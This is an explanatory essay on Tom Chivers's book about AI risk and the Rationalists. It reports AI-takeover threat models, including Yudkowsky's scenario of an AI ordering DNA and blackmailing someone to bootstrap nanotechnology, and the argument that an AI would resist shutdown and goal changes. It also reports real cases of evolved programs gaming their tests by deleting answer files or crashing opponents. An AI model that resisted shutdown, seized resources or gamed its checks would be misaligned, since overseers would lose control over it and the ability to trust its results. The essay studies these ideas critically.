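# Tom Chivers's The AI Does Not Hate You (2019) as an explanation of AI risk for general readers

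## The book, its author and the people it describes

In *The AI Does Not Hate You* (2019), the British journalist Tom Chivers explains to general readers why some people expect advanced artificial intelligence to endanger humanity. He also portrays the Rationalists, the community that did most to develop and spread the argument. Weidenfeld & Nicolson published the hardback in London on 13 June 2019, and the paperback came out later as *The Rationalist's Guide to the Galaxy*. The book was Chivers's first and, as far as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson knew when he wrote his *Book Review* (2019), the first by anyone about the modern Rationalists.

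Chivers is a journalist, not a computer scientist. He took a first in philosophy at the University of Liverpool and a master's degree at King's College London's Centre of Medical Law and Ethics, according to *Tom Chivers*, a short author biography from The Transmitter. He worked at the *Daily Telegraph* from 2007 to 2014 and joined BuzzFeed UK as a science writer in 2015. In a March 2021 Q&A on the Effective Altruism Forum, Chivers described leaving BuzzFeed as half jump, half push. He said the company was cutting staff in late 2017, and he took voluntary redundancy because he had a book to write and might have lost the job anyway. Since then he has mostly been a commentator, first as a freelance and at the website UnHerd, and later at the news start-up Semafor.

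### How the book came about

The book began with a review Chivers wrote for the *Telegraph* of *Superintelligence* (2014), by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom. Bostrom's book is a long and fairly technical study of how machines might come to outthink people and why people might then fail to control them. In *Are you a wamb or a nerd?* (2022), an episode of the podcast Clearer Thinking, Chivers said he had noticed a point that most reviewers missed, that a machine might do exactly what its makers told it to do and that this could be very different from what they wanted. Other reviewers made jokes about Skynet, the computer system that turns on humanity in the *Terminator* films, though he fears his own review ran with a Terminator picture too. Afterwards Paul Crowley, a Google engineer and a Rationalist, emailed Chivers to tell him he had got the point.

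This is Chivers's own account, given from memory some seven years later, and it flatters him a little. But he was not alone in complaining about the other reviewers. Miles Brundage, then a researcher at Arizona State University, reviewed Bostrom's book for an academic journal in *Taking Superintelligence Seriously*, and also wrote that mischaracterisations of Bostrom's ideas were widespread.

Crowley suggested some reading, and Chivers kept going. He read Slate Star Codex, the blog of the psychiatrist Scott Alexander, and by about 2015 he had read the Sequences, the very long series of essays by Eliezer Yudkowsky that most Rationalists treat as their founding text. He told Clearer Thinking that he liked how the project kept growing, which he compared to pulling a thread on a jumper until it unravels. Yudkowsky wanted to explain why AI was dangerous, but to do that he had to explain what intelligence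 is, and then how it differs from human intelligence, and he ended up building a whole worldview.

In March 2016, AlphaGo, a program built by Google's AI company DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, 4–1. Scientific American's *How the Computer Beat the Go Player* called the win the highest accomplishment to date in machine learning. Chivers wrote about the match for BuzzFeed and gave a good part of the article to an idea from a Facebook post by Yudkowsky. The idea was that a program cannot win at Go by brute calculation and needs something closer to intuition, so the victory was a sign of progress towards more general abilities. The post was probably the one that the Future of Life Institute reprinted as *Eliezer Yudkowsky on AlphaGo's Wins* (2016). Yudkowsky wrote it while AlphaGo was ahead, and later added a note that the program's defeat in the fourth game had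 partly invalidated it.

A literary agent had been buying Chivers lunches and telling him to write a book, without much idea of what it should be about. After the AlphaGo article, the agent suggested the Rationalists. Chivers wrote a proposal, flew to California, took a room above a nightclub in Berkeley and asked people for interviews, and some agreed. Aaronson reports that Yudkowsky would answer only technical questions, and only by Skype.

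### The Rationalists

Chivers gives a short history of the community in *Maybe the Rationalists are right*, an Irish Times article he wrote to accompany the book. The Rationalists, who worried about AI from the start, grew out of two groups: transhumanists, who hoped to live for ever or copy their minds onto computers, and "singularitarians", who thought AI would bring a glorious future. They met on email lists in the late 1990s and then gathered around Yudkowsky's essays, which ended up on the website LessWrong. They say they want to reason better by noticing the predictable errors of human judgement, attaching probabilities to beliefs, and following an argument to its conclusion even when the conclusion sounds odd.

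Yudkowsky is the central figure. He has no conventional academic career. He founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small organisation devoted to making advanced AI safe. Bostrom, who ran Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute in 2019, is better described as an ally. His book brought many of the same ideas to people who would never have read LessWrong.

It is hard to say who else counts as a rationalist. Chivers pictures the community as a set of concentric circles. The outermost holds people who once read a Scott Alexander essay and quite enjoyed it, and the innermost is a single room where Yudkowsky, Alexander and two others are playing a game. He puts himself somewhere in the middle and calls himself "rationalist-adjacent". Some outsiders have called the community a cult, and he devotes a chapter to that charge.

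### Some terms

Most AI systems do one kind of task. An artificial general intelligence, or AGI, would be able to do all the mental tasks a human can. A superintelligence would be far better than the best humans in nearly every mental field. According to an early description of *The AI Does Not Hate You* by the literary agency Janklow & Nesbit, Chivers thinks people picture such machines badly because the only general intelligence they have met is human, so they imagine a machine that develops feelings and morals as it becomes more intelligent.

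An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of something about as bad. In an interview with Ian Leslie for *A.I. risk for dummies* (2023), Chivers described the second possibility as humanity being stuck forever in a terrible state, with all its potential lost. The definition is strict enough that, on his reading of the science, climate change probably falls outside it, even though it makes the world much worse than it would have been.

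The remaining terms describe what an agent, whether a person or a machine, is trying to do. A final goal is something the agent wants for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is something it wants only as a means. If someone saves money to buy a boat, and wants the boat in order to be at sea, then being at sea is the final goal, and the money and the boat are instrumental goals.

A utility function is a rule that gives every possible outcome a number. An agent with a utility function $U$ picks the action $a$ for which the average of those numbers, weighted by how likely each outcome $o$ is, comes out highest:

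$$EU(a) = \sum_{o} P(o \mid a)\, U(o)$$

Suppose a delivery robot scores 10 if a parcel arrives on time and 0 if it doesn't. The fast route works nine times in ten, for an expected score of 9, and the careful route works eight times in ten, for an expected score of 8. The robot takes the fast route even if it runs through a playground, because the score depends only on whether the parcel arrives on time.

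The idea is clear for a machine like this one but harder for people to apply to themselves. A long-standing member of the community, whose *Book review* appeared in October 2019, thought Chivers only partly succeeded in applying it to humans, because lay readers so easily mistake their subgoals for their ultimate goals. In interviews Chivers tends to say "reward function" instead. Strictly, that term means the scoring used to train a system, and a trained system does not necessarily have a high score as its goal.

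### The argument in outline

Taken from the chapter titles, the Irish Times article and the interviews, the case that Chivers sets out runs roughly as follows.

1. People will probably build AGI, perhaps within decades. It could then improve itself, or design better successors, until it was superintelligent, and this might happen fast. Chivers supports the dates with surveys of AI researchers.
2. A machine pursues the goal it actually has, and its makers will find it very hard to state a goal that covers everything they care about. His picture of this is Mickey Mouse's enchanted broom.
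3. More intelligence does not mend a bad goal. A machine could be brilliant at getting what it wants and still want something stupid.
4. Almost whatever its final goal, a machine has reason to stay switched on, to keep that goal from being changed, and to collect resources. Chivers explains this with a machine that only wants to win at chess.
5. So a superintelligence whose goal leaves people out could destroy them with no ill will at all. This is the point of the book's title.

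Leslie sorted the same material into two beliefs: that AGI is possible and not far off, and that there is some reason it would destroy us. The division is useful because the two beliefs depend on different evidence. Step 1 is a forecast, so each year of progress or stagnation in the laboratories bears on it. Steps 2 to 4 are claims about how goals work in any capable agent, and a reader could accept all three while thinking AGI was centuries away. Step 3 counters the most common lay objection, that a really clever machine would know better. Step 4 is needed because, without it, a machine with a badly chosen goal might be merely useless.

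The list also depends on two unstated assumptions. The first is that the machine will be an agent with a goal, trying to increase some number, whereas a calculator or a search engine just returns an answer. The second is that nobody and nothing will stop it. Chivers has a chapter on keeping an AI locked in a "box", but *Book review* found only vague hints in the book about why other AIs couldn't stop a bad one. This is a real gap, because many leading Rationalists think a single AI would pull decisively ahead of the rest, and others dispute this.

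Step 1 was harder for readers to imagine in 2019 than it is now. The strongest systems were still narrow, and those that played Go at a superhuman level could do almost nothing else. Poole, reviewing the book for the *Spectator*, pointed out that much so-called AI still depended on hidden human labour, such as the thousands of people hired to check recordings from phone assistants.

### The plan of the book

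The AI argument fills less than a third of the main text. The table of contents that Barnes & Noble prints on its website lists an introduction, nine parts and 42 short chapters:

| Part | Title | Chapters | Pages |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Introductions | 1–2 | 13–32 |
| 2 | The Paperclip Apocalypse | 3–17 | 33–116 |
| 3 | The Ways of Bayes | 18–20 | 117–142 |
| 4 | Biases | 21–27 | 143–164 |
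| 5 | Raising the Sanity Waterline | 28–31 | 165–182 |
| 6 | Decline and Diaspora | 32–33 | 183–196 |
| 7 | Dark Sides | 34–37 | 197–226 |
| 8 | Doing Good Better | 38–39 | 227–250 |
| 9 | The Base Rate of the Apocalypse | 40–42 | 251–272 |

Part 2 has 15 chapters in 84 pages, averaging under six pages each. Chivers starts with what AI is, its history and when AGI might arrive, then moves to existential risk and why engineers might have only one chance to get a superintelligence right. Chapters 8 to 11 are about goals, and chapters 12 to 14 are about speed. The title of chapter 14, "FOOOOOM", is Rationalist slang for an AI that improves itself very suddenly.

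After that he leaves AI for more than a hundred pages. Parts 3 to 5 are about reasoning. They cover Bayes' theorem (the rule for revising a probability when new evidence comes in), then a catalogue of biases, then habits that are supposed to help. Parts 6 and 7 are about the community and the accusations against it. Part 8 introduces effective altruism, a movement of people who use evidence and arithmetic to decide where their money or working lives will do most good. AI returns in chapter 39, as a cause competing for donations with things like malaria nets. This order looks odd for a book about AI risk, but makes more sense as a smaller version of what Chivers admired in the Sequences, where the problem of AI leads into all the other topics.

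Part 9 is partly about Chivers himself. He asks what anyone is doing about the danger, then works through his own mixed feelings with an exercise taught by the Center for Applied Rationality, a Rationalist training organisation. He does not think AI will definitely destroy humanity, but he also does not think the chance is small enough to ignore. He sees a "small but non-negligible probability" that people will one day credit Yudkowsky and Bostrom with saving the world. Marginal Revolution reprinted this passage before the book's publication, in a blog post also titled *The AI Does Not Hate You*.

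### Chivers's own short version

That passage is one of the few longer extracts from the book that are freely available. Aaronson quotes another, from pages 214 and 215, about a row over feminism, and reviewers quote scattered sentences. Part 2 contains the AI argument, but little more than its chapter titles is freely available. For the rest, readers without the book have Chivers's own retelling in articles and interviews. The interviews are fuller and livelier, but he gave the long one, to Leslie, in the spring of 2023, after ChatGPT had changed what he and everybody else expected.

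The Irish Times article is the better guide to the argument as Chivers put it in 2019. It opens with the remark "I don't expect your children to die of old age," which also gives the book's introduction its title. Church Times' *Mind of its own* (2019) attributes the remark to a Google engineer, and the passage on Marginal Revolution identifies him as Crowley. He meant that AI would either kill the children or make them immortal. Chivers then discusses the surveys and tells readers to forget the Terminator and think of Mickey's broom. He gives two reasons for worry, the possible speed of the change and the chess machine's incentive to stay plugged in. He finishes by describing some small programs that had already cheated at their tasks and comparing the risk from AI with the risk of his children dying on the roads.

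The article includes four of the five steps. It omits the third, the argument that a very intelligent machine would keep a stupid goal. Chivers may have run out of room, since the book has a whole chapter on it. But a newspaper reader who had only the article could fairly have asked why a machine clever enough to outwit humanity would not also be clever enough to see what its makers had meant.

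## The title sentence about atoms

Chivers took his title from a sentence Yudkowsky wrote in 2006: "The AI does not hate you, nor does it love you ..." The last clause gives the reason to worry about an AI even if it doesn't hate us.

The source is *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, Yudkowsky's chapter in Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), a collection of essays on disasters that could strike all of humanity. Yudkowsky's draft is dated 31 August 2006. In the chapter as Oxford University Press printed it, the sentence begins "The AI neither hates you, nor loves you". Chivers's title therefore follows the draft, which Yudkowsky offers for free on his website. The jacket of the hardback also shortens "made out of atoms" to "made of atoms".

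### The passage around it

In the chapter, the sentence comes at the end of a scenario about speed. Yudkowsky first points out that brains are slow. The fastest neurons fire about 1,000 times a second, and their signals travel at about 150 metres a second, roughly one two-millionth of the speed of light. He concludes that physics would allow a mind that thinks like a human but a million times faster, completing a year's thinking in 31 seconds.

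One might reply that a fast mind still has to wait for slow human hands. Yudkowsky thinks it would put all its effort into getting faster ones. His main candidate is molecular nanotechnology, meaning machines that build things by moving individual molecules into place, and he sketches one way an AI might get it:

1. The AI works out how to design proteins that fold into whatever shapes it needs.
2. It emails DNA sequences to commercial laboratories that make such things to order and post them.
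3. It pays, blackmails or fools somebody into mixing the contents of the vials.
4. The proteins form a crude molecular machine that can take instructions, perhaps as sound from a speaker attached to the beaker.
5. That machine builds a better one, which builds a better one again.

Yudkowsky guessed that all this might take a week once the AI could solve the protein problem. After that, it could rearrange all the matter in the solar system to suit its goal, and people would die unless that goal specifically accounted for what happened to living things. The sentence about atoms comes next. Yudkowsky acknowledged that he had simply thought up the scenario, and added that an AI with thousands of years of thinking time would probably find a better route.

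The first step no longer looks exotic, since DeepMind's AlphaFold can predict the shapes of most proteins and biologists now use AI to design new ones. The last two are as speculative as ever. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, used molecular nanotechnology again in the extinction scenario of their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They accept on the book's website that the specific technologies are guesses, but think it much safer to predict that a superintelligence's technology would run close to the physical limits (*Why did you write the ending in the way that you did?*). Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, told The Spectator that the scenario was "crap", that robots always take far longer to deploy than anyone imagines, and that people would have time to stop a malevolent AI (*Why we must pull the plug on superintelligence*, 2025).

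The disagreement matters because an indifferent AI is dangerous only if it is powerful. Yudkowsky's sentence follows three pages on how an AI might come to control matter on a huge scale, and the quotation alone omits them. Yudkowsky allows for "other rapid infrastructure", so the argument doesn't strictly require nanotechnology, but it does require some way for the machine to remake the physical world faster than people can respond.

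### Indifference instead of malice

The sentence does very well at getting readers past the Terminator. Skynet attacks people because it regards them as enemies, so a reader who has it in mind will naturally ask why a computer would come to hate anybody, and the worry seems silly if no good answer turns up. In his title, Chivers agrees that the machine has no hatred. The rest of the quotation explains why that is no comfort, since an AI could harm people in the way a builder pours concrete over an ants' nest, with nothing against the ants.

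Yudkowsky, like Chivers after him, thought people imagine such machines as far too human. The draft opens with a section on anthropomorphism, the habit of expecting human qualities in things that aren't human. People evolved to predict each other by putting themselves in the other person's place, and they do the same with computers and aliens. His example is the old science-fiction magazine cover on which a giant insect carries off a woman in a torn dress, presumably drawn without considering why an insect would want her.

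He also cites a 1996 experiment in which the psychologists Barrett and Keil gave one group stories about God and another group the same stories about Uncomp, a superintelligent computer with sensors covering the whole Earth. People who firmly believed that God could be everywhere at once still retold the stories as if he were in one place, doing one thing at a time. The Uncomp group made the same kind of mistake, though less often. This is decent evidence that people can explicitly believe something is not like a person and still picture it as one.

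The sentence rules out love as well as hate, which a lay reader can easily miss. Yudkowsky asserts here, without argument, that a very wise machine won't be kind, though many people expect it to be. He gives his reasons elsewhere. Most later debate about the line has been over whether he is justified in claiming "nor does it love you".

### Opportunity cost

Yudkowsky restated the idea in March 2016 for Bryan Caplan, an economist at George Mason University. He listed four claims about dangerous AI and asked Caplan which he denied. Caplan answered on his blog. In Yudkowsky's version, the machine is a paperclip maximiser, an imagined superintelligence whose only final goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It doesn't hate you, but it could turn your atoms into paperclips, so "leaving you alive represents an opportunity cost". An opportunity cost is what you give up by not putting something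 to its best alternative use.

This is more exact than the original, and one can write it down. Suppose the machine can make $N$ paperclips if it uses everything within reach, and $N - n$ if it leaves people alone with what they need to live. Its utility function counts paperclips and nothing else, so it prefers $N$ to $N - n$ whenever

$$n > 0$$

The cost $n$ doesn't have to be large. A single paperclip would do, because there is nothing on the other side of the scales.

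Caplan's whole reply to this claim was "Agree", but he still wasn't worried. He saw no reason to think AI would gain abilities very quickly, and he thought "not automatically nice" was a weak reason for alarm, since no creature or species is automatically nice. He did think some AIs might be dangerous, mainly because governments would make them so on purpose. So a reader can accept the sentence in Chivers's title and still reject most of what the Rationalists conclude from it.

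### Are the atoms worth having?

Taken literally, the sentence describes a poor motive for the machine, because human bodies contain very little of the Earth's matter. Eight billion people, at an average of about 50 kg including children, have a combined mass of about $4 \times 10^{11}$ kg, while the Earth's mass is about $6 \times 10^{24}$ kg.

$$\frac{4 \times 10^{11}}{6 \times 10^{24}} \approx 7 \times 10^{-14}$$

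All human bodies together make up less than one ten-trillionth of the Earth's mass. Their atoms are mostly oxygen, carbon and hydrogen, which a machine could get from sea water and rock without people resisting.

Readers made roughly this objection in the comments on Caplan's post. One thought an indifferent AI would be just as likely to ignore people and move into space, where conditions would suit it better. He quoted the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber, who had said that people are much cleverer than ants but don't exterminate them, except for the few that get into the house.

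Soares answers the objection in *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023), and hardly mentions atoms after quoting the line. He first argues that living things are fuel. He recalls that burning a square metre of the biosphere yields about ten times the energy of a day's sunlight on the same area, though he admits he hadn't checked the figure in years. If it's right, everything alive on Earth holds about as much energy as ten days of sunlight. That is a small gain for a machine with a solar system to exploit, but the machine can use both, so long as the biosphere yields more energy than it takes to collect.

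The sun's energy is a much better reason for a machine to kill us than our atoms are. If the machine surrounds the sun with collectors (a Dyson sphere), the Earth freezes, whether or not the machine has a use for our atoms. Soares also points out that people who have just built one superintelligence might build another, which could be a serious rival. Killing them might be easier than guarding against that for ever.

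He compares people to horses. The number of horses fell steeply once there were cars, and many of those that remain are alive because somebody likes having them around. I think this is a better picture for a general reader than the atoms, because it shows a population shrinking without any massacre or ill will, and it shows what the survivors depend on.

### The cheapness of mercy

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, accepted much of this but thought Soares had missed the main question. He replied under the post that an AI would gain very little by killing everyone, perhaps between a billionth and a trillionth of the resources available to it. Keeping the Earth habitable might slow its expansion by about a month. An AI with so little to lose would spare people if it had even a very faint preference for their survival.

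In the notation above, let the machine's utility function also value human survival, at $w$ paperclips. It now spares people whenever

$$w > n$$

Christiano argued that $n$ is so small that $w$ could be almost nothing. He estimated that a trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and people spend far more than that on preserving the environment and on respecting gods they don't believe in. An AI would have dealt with the civilisation that made it, and he saw many ways it might come to care slightly about that civilisation. He knew of no plausible account of AI psychology that would make anyone confident it wouldn't.

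In a 2024 Twitter thread, Yudkowsky replied to a cruder version of the argument, in which some enthusiasts for fast AI development claimed that superintelligences would leave the Earth alone because the solar system is so big. He calculated that the Earth catches about $4.5 \times 10^{-10}$ of the sun's light, so a machine that left a gap in its Dyson sphere for our benefit would give up that fraction of its energy. The same fraction of the fortune of Bernard Arnault, the luxury-goods billionaire, who had about $170 billion at the time, is $77. Yudkowsky argued that a superintelligence would not spare the sunlight just because the loss was small, as Arnault would not send someone $77 just because he could afford to.

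Yudkowsky didn't think people could buy the sunlight from an AI either. Economists since Ricardo have known that two countries can both gain from trade even when one is better at producing everything. But the less productive side may not earn enough to support itself, and gains from trade didn't save horses when cars replaced them.

The two men nearly agree on how much sunlight it would take to spare humanity. Yudkowsky's figure, a bit under one part in two billion, falls inside Christiano's range. He also pointed out that human bodies run on about 100 watts each, so 800 gigawatts would keep everyone going, which is a few millionths of the sunlight reaching the Earth. They disagree about $w$. Yudkowsky says that Arnault could pay for a $77 biscuit if he wanted to, but that the outcome depends almost entirely on whether he wants to. Christiano agrees, and thinks an AI would quite likely have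 at least a slight desire to spare us.

Yudkowsky is right on the narrower point that the size of the solar system wouldn't protect anyone from a machine that doesn't care about people at all. But his analogy assumes that human survival is, for the AI, just one of billions of things it could spend $77 on, and Christiano had given reasons to doubt that. Soares conceded that an AI might well care a tiny bit about something rather like humans, but he expected it to satisfy that preference with an improved imitation of humanity, which he didn't count as survival. He also thought it plausible that an AI would store copies of people's brains and sell them to aliens, a scenario far from anything a newspaper reader would recognise.

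Christiano put the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions of people at around 50 per cent. He thought the most likely causes were wars between AI systems, in which a few days' advantage could matter enormously, and weaker AIs that had to kill or threaten people to win. An AI might also have some particular use for the Earth, or just dislike people. He ranked complete indifference, the case in the book's title, below all of these. Ryan Greenblatt similarly concluded in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* that many people would die but literal extinction "seems unlikely".

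How much this matters depends on what one is worried about. An AI that took the rest of the universe and left humanity a small reserve would still be an existential catastrophe by Chivers's definition. Soares cares mostly about humanity's long-term prospects and showed some impatience with the question. Another participant objected that most people care far more about whether they and their families will be killed. He argued that telling the public this outcome is nearly certain, if it isn't, would be deceptive, just as climate campaigners shouldn't claim that a missed emissions target will kill everybody. The objection has some force against a book that opens with a remark about the reader's children. But Chivers claims only that the danger is too likely to ignore, and "the AI may not love you enough" would be sufficient to support that claim.

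### The quotation goes and comes back

The book's working title was *The Rationalists*. It was published in 2019 as *The AI Does Not Hate You*, and Chivers kept the community in the subtitle, *The Rationalists and Their Quest to Save the World*. The paperback, published on 7 January 2021, replaced the quotation with *The Rationalist's Guide to the Galaxy*, after Douglas Adams. The publisher's description of the paperback starts with paperclips and Mickey Mouse. The new title suits the contents better. It also helps people browsing in a bookshop, who would have seen only the reassuring half of Yudkowsky's sentence on the old cover.

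The line was still being quoted in September 2025, when Yudkowsky and Soares's book came out. The Spectator used the shorter "made of atoms" form to explain why a superintelligence would have no use for people, and attributed it to something Yudkowsky had said elsewhere. The same article retells the book's story of how the world ends, in which an AI called Sable covers the sky with solar cells until the crops fail, and then runs so many fusion generators that the oceans boil. Nearly everyone dies of hunger or heat, without Sable ever needing their atoms.

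## Mickey Mouse, paperclips and instructions that go wrong

An indifferent machine is a threat only if its goal doesn't take people into account, so Chivers has to explain why competent engineers might give it such a goal. Researchers use the term "value specification" for the problem of stating a goal so that a machine pursuing it produces what people actually want. In The Irish Times, Chivers writes that an AI is unlikely to break its programming or go rogue. He says it will do exactly what we tell it, but because it isn't human it might interpret the instruction in "subtly terrible ways". He asks readers to think of Disney's *Fantasia* (1940) instead of the Terminator. In the film, Mickey Mouse, a sorcerer's apprentice, enchants a broom to fetch water, and it keeps fetching water until the workshop floods.

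Skynet disobeys, so a viewer of *Terminator* will naturally think the answer is a more obedient machine. That remedy wouldn't help in *Fantasia*, where Mickey's broom already obeys him perfectly.

### The broom as a calculation

Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, turned the cartoon into arithmetic in a talk at Google, which became MIRI's *Ensuring smarter-than-human intelligence has a positive outcome*. He imagines Mickey writing a program for the broom, with this utility function:

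$$U_{\text{broom}} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the cauldron is full} \\ 0 & \text{if the cauldron is empty} \end{cases}$$

The broom then takes an action with a high expected score. The goal seems modest because the broom can never score more than 1. It doesn't get a point for every bucket, so it has no direct reason to overfill the cauldron.

The trouble is that the broom can't be certain the cauldron is full. There might be a slow leak, or "full" might turn out to mean slightly above the brim. Suppose it puts the chance that the cauldron is full at 99%, and one more bucket would raise that to 99.9%:

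$$EU(\text{stop}) = 0.99 \times 1 + 0.01 \times 0 = 0.99$$

$$EU(\text{pour}) = 0.999 \times 1 + 0.001 \times 0 = 0.999$$

So the broom pours another bucket, which might raise the chance to 99.99%. That is a gain of only 0.0009, but the broom gains nothing by leaving the floor dry. It has no reason to stop as long as there is water to fetch and each bucket helps a little.

Mickey would score things differently. Soares gives him 1 for a full cauldron, minus 10 for a flooded workshop, minus 1,000,000 if someone gets killed, and plus 0.2 if it's funny, followed by "a whole lot more". The flood penalty alone would be enough to change the broom's behaviour. If the next bucket adds 0.009 to the chance of a full cauldron and $q$ to the chance of a flood, the broom should pour only when

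$$0.009 > 10q$$

A bucket that adds more than about one chance in 1,100 of a flood is then not worth carrying.

Mickey could easily add that line to the program, but he'd still have to think of everything covered by "a whole lot more". Soares quotes Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, on why omissions do so much damage. A system that optimises some variables will often push the others to extreme values, and people may care about one of those. The delivery robot's route through the playground is a mild example.

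Another fix is to penalize the broom for effort. With a penalty of 0.001 per bucket, the broom still carries the bucket worth 0.009 but stops before the next, which is worth only 0.0009. This works for the cartoon. A cleverer machine might find a plan that needed few buckets but was dreadful in some other way, such as diverting a river through the workshop, so the penalty has to cover the right things, which brings back the original problem. Soares treated "don't try too hard" as an open research question. He said that even with an arbitrarily large computer he couldn't make a smarter-than-human AI put a strawberry on a plate without catastrophic side effects.

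The flood therefore happens because Mickey's goal is incomplete and the broom pursues it without limit. An incomplete goal would do much less harm in a machine that made a moderate effort and then stopped. The Irish Times article explains only the incomplete goal. Chivers does introduce expected utility in the book, and an extract describes the broom doing "whatever it thinks is most likely" to fill the cauldron.

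### Where Chivers got the broom

Soares had published his talk by April 2017, two years before the book. He drew the same contrast in a March 2018 interview, Nautilus' *Scary AI Is More "Fantasia" Than "Terminator"*. He said that laypeople think of the *Terminator* films, but that the "Sorcerer's Apprentice" suits the problem better, because a broom can make a full cauldron more certain by flooding the workshop.

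Chivers's eighth chapter is called "Paperclips and Mickey Mouse", according to the Barnes & Noble contents list. The extract printed in the Church Times as *AI: Brooms on a mission* (2019) comes from a later part of the argument, about why an AI would protect its goals. It does not name Soares, but its broom, cauldron, utility function and expected score are all in his talk. It also includes the axe with which Mickey tries to stop the broom.

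Soares is very probably the source, though Chivers may have picked the idea up second-hand from one of the many people he interviewed. The contrast had become common among people who explain AI safety. Another introductory lecture, *1hr talk intro to AGI safety*, also says that *The Terminator* is the wrong film and *The Sorcerer's Apprentice* the right one. The calculation is more distinctive, and it comes from Soares.

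### The paperclip maximiser

Chivers pairs the broom with the paperclip maximiser, which Bostrom made famous. The machine improves its factory, then needs more metal, more energy and more computing power, and its goal never gives it a reason to leave anything alone. *Why an AI apocalypse could happen*, Mak's review for Reuters Breakingviews, quotes Chivers's description of the result as "a solar system in which every single atom has been turned into" paperclips, machines for making them, or computers for working out how to make more.

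The paperclip goal has no upper limit, whereas the broom's score stops at 1. Bostrom argues in *Superintelligence* that asking for a fixed number of paperclips wouldn't solve the problem. An AI told to make exactly a million could never be quite sure it had counted correctly, so it would keep building better ways to count them. The broom has the same problem. This is a good reason for putting the two stories in the same chapter, because readers who knew only the paperclip story might think a fixed number was enough.

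The paperclip goal is deliberately trivial. According to Mak, Chivers's point is that even "thoroughly innocuous-seeming goals could be an existential threat". But the triviality also makes the story easy to dismiss, since nobody would build a superintelligence to make paperclips. Chivers's second example uses a goal people do have, ridding the world of cancer. The AI finds that biochemistry is hard and hacking into missile silos is easy, so it eliminates cancer by killing everyone.

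He told Leslie that this example was silly but simple. It doesn't quite work by his own account, because later in the same interview he says that, as he understands it, humanity would survive even the worst nuclear war. The survivors would still get cancer, so the AI would need a more thorough plan. The example does show that a numerical target can represent something everyone wants and still be met in a terrible way.

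The science-fiction writer Ted Chiang has a different complaint, which the historian Jill Lepore retold for Scientific American. On his reading, the people who worry about paperclips are describing how their own employers behave. He argues that the modern corporation already pursues a goal single-mindedly, without pity or any other sense of accountability, and will destroy a wetland or cut down a forest to get what it needs.

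He may well be right about why the story is compelling, but this doesn't count against the argument. Corporations consist of people, who need clean air and obey at least some laws, yet corporations still do a lot of damage in pursuit of a simple target. A machine with a simple target might have neither restraint. Chivers makes a similar comparison when he applies Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target, to English schools. When the government rewarded schools for the number of pupils with grades A to C, teachers concentrated on the children at the boundary between C and D and neglected the others. Those teachers knew what the government really wanted, and most had gone into teaching because they wanted it too.

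### Programs that had already cheated

Chivers took his real cases from *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018), a collection of 32 anecdotes from researchers who breed computer programs. The researcher starts with a population of programs, scores each one with an automatic rule called the fitness function, and copies the best scorers with small random changes. The process repeats for many generations. The researchers often found that they had asked for something quite different from what they meant, and Lehman and colleagues compare this to stories about genies.

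The noughts-and-crosses case dates from 1997, when students in a graduate AI class at the University of Texas at Austin held a five-in-a-row tournament on an infinitely large board. One entry was an evolved neural network that could choose extremely distant squares because of how it encoded its moves. When it did, the opposing programs enlarged their representation of the board to include the square, ran out of memory and crashed. A crash counted as a forfeit, so evolution favoured networks that made such a move straight away.

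Two more cases involve programs that evolved to fix faulty code. A system called GenProg repairs a program by breeding variants of it and keeping those that pass the most tests. Researchers at MIT Lincoln Labs gave it a broken sorting program, with tests that checked whether the numbers in the output were in order. GenProg made the program return an empty list every time, which passed because an empty list has nothing out of order. In a separate experiment, the scoring code compared each program's output with an ideal answer stored in text files. One program deleted the files when it ran. Because of how the researchers had written the scoring code, that program and all the others then got perfect marks.

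Chivers has told these stories several times, and the details vary:

| Source | Noughts and crosses | Sorting and deleted files |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lehman and colleagues | Infinite board, with moves "very, very far away" | One program returns an empty list; a different program deletes the target files |
| The Irish Times | Impossible moves billions of squares away from the board | A sorting program deletes the target files, then returns empty lists |
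| Mak, describing the book | Moves billions of squares away from the board, in an online tournament | A program meant to copy text files deletes them, then turns in blank sheets |
| Leslie, interviewing Chivers | A board with hundreds of squares, and moves trillions of squares outside it | Neither story |

The mention of billions is harmless, since Lehman and colleagues give no figure and a network of that design could easily have produced a number that large. Describing the moves as outside the board is a little misleading because an infinite board has no outside, although they do call the moves "non-existent".

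The Irish Times version of the other story combines two cases into something that no program did. The task and the empty list come from the GenProg case, and the deleted files come from the other one. In Mak's account of the book, the program that deletes the files is supposed to be copying text, which is much closer to the original. So the book probably keeps the cases apart, and Chivers seems to have merged them when he shortened the material for a newspaper.

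This small slip blurs a useful distinction between a weak test and a test the program can tamper with. The empty list passed because the researchers had written a weak test. If they had also checked that the output contained the same numbers as the input, GenProg would have had to do some sorting. The program that deleted the files interfered with the standard its output was compared against, and defining a good answer more carefully wouldn't have helped while the program could still reach the file holding that standard. People who build a powerful AI would need to specify the goal well and keep the machine from tampering with whatever records its success.

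Chivers also writes that the sorting program "realised" it could get away with this, but the programs in these experiments didn't realise anything. Random changes produced a program that deleted files, and selection kept it because it scored well. His wording makes the programs sound as if they were scheming, which is a pity in an article that began by telling people to stop thinking of machines as villains. His conclusion still holds, though. If blind trial and error can find ways to score well without doing what people meant, a system that can plan should find them faster.

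The story he told Leslie about walking has changed more. In his version, a program that had to travel from one point to another evolved into a tall tower with weights on top, which fell over towards its target. The original is Karl Sims's 1994 work on simulated creatures made of blocks. Sims gave them no target and scored them on their average speed over ten simulated seconds. Instead of growing useful legs, they grew tall and rigid and toppled over. The weights may come from another experiment in the collection, on jumping, in which creatures evolved a large "head" on a long thin pole.

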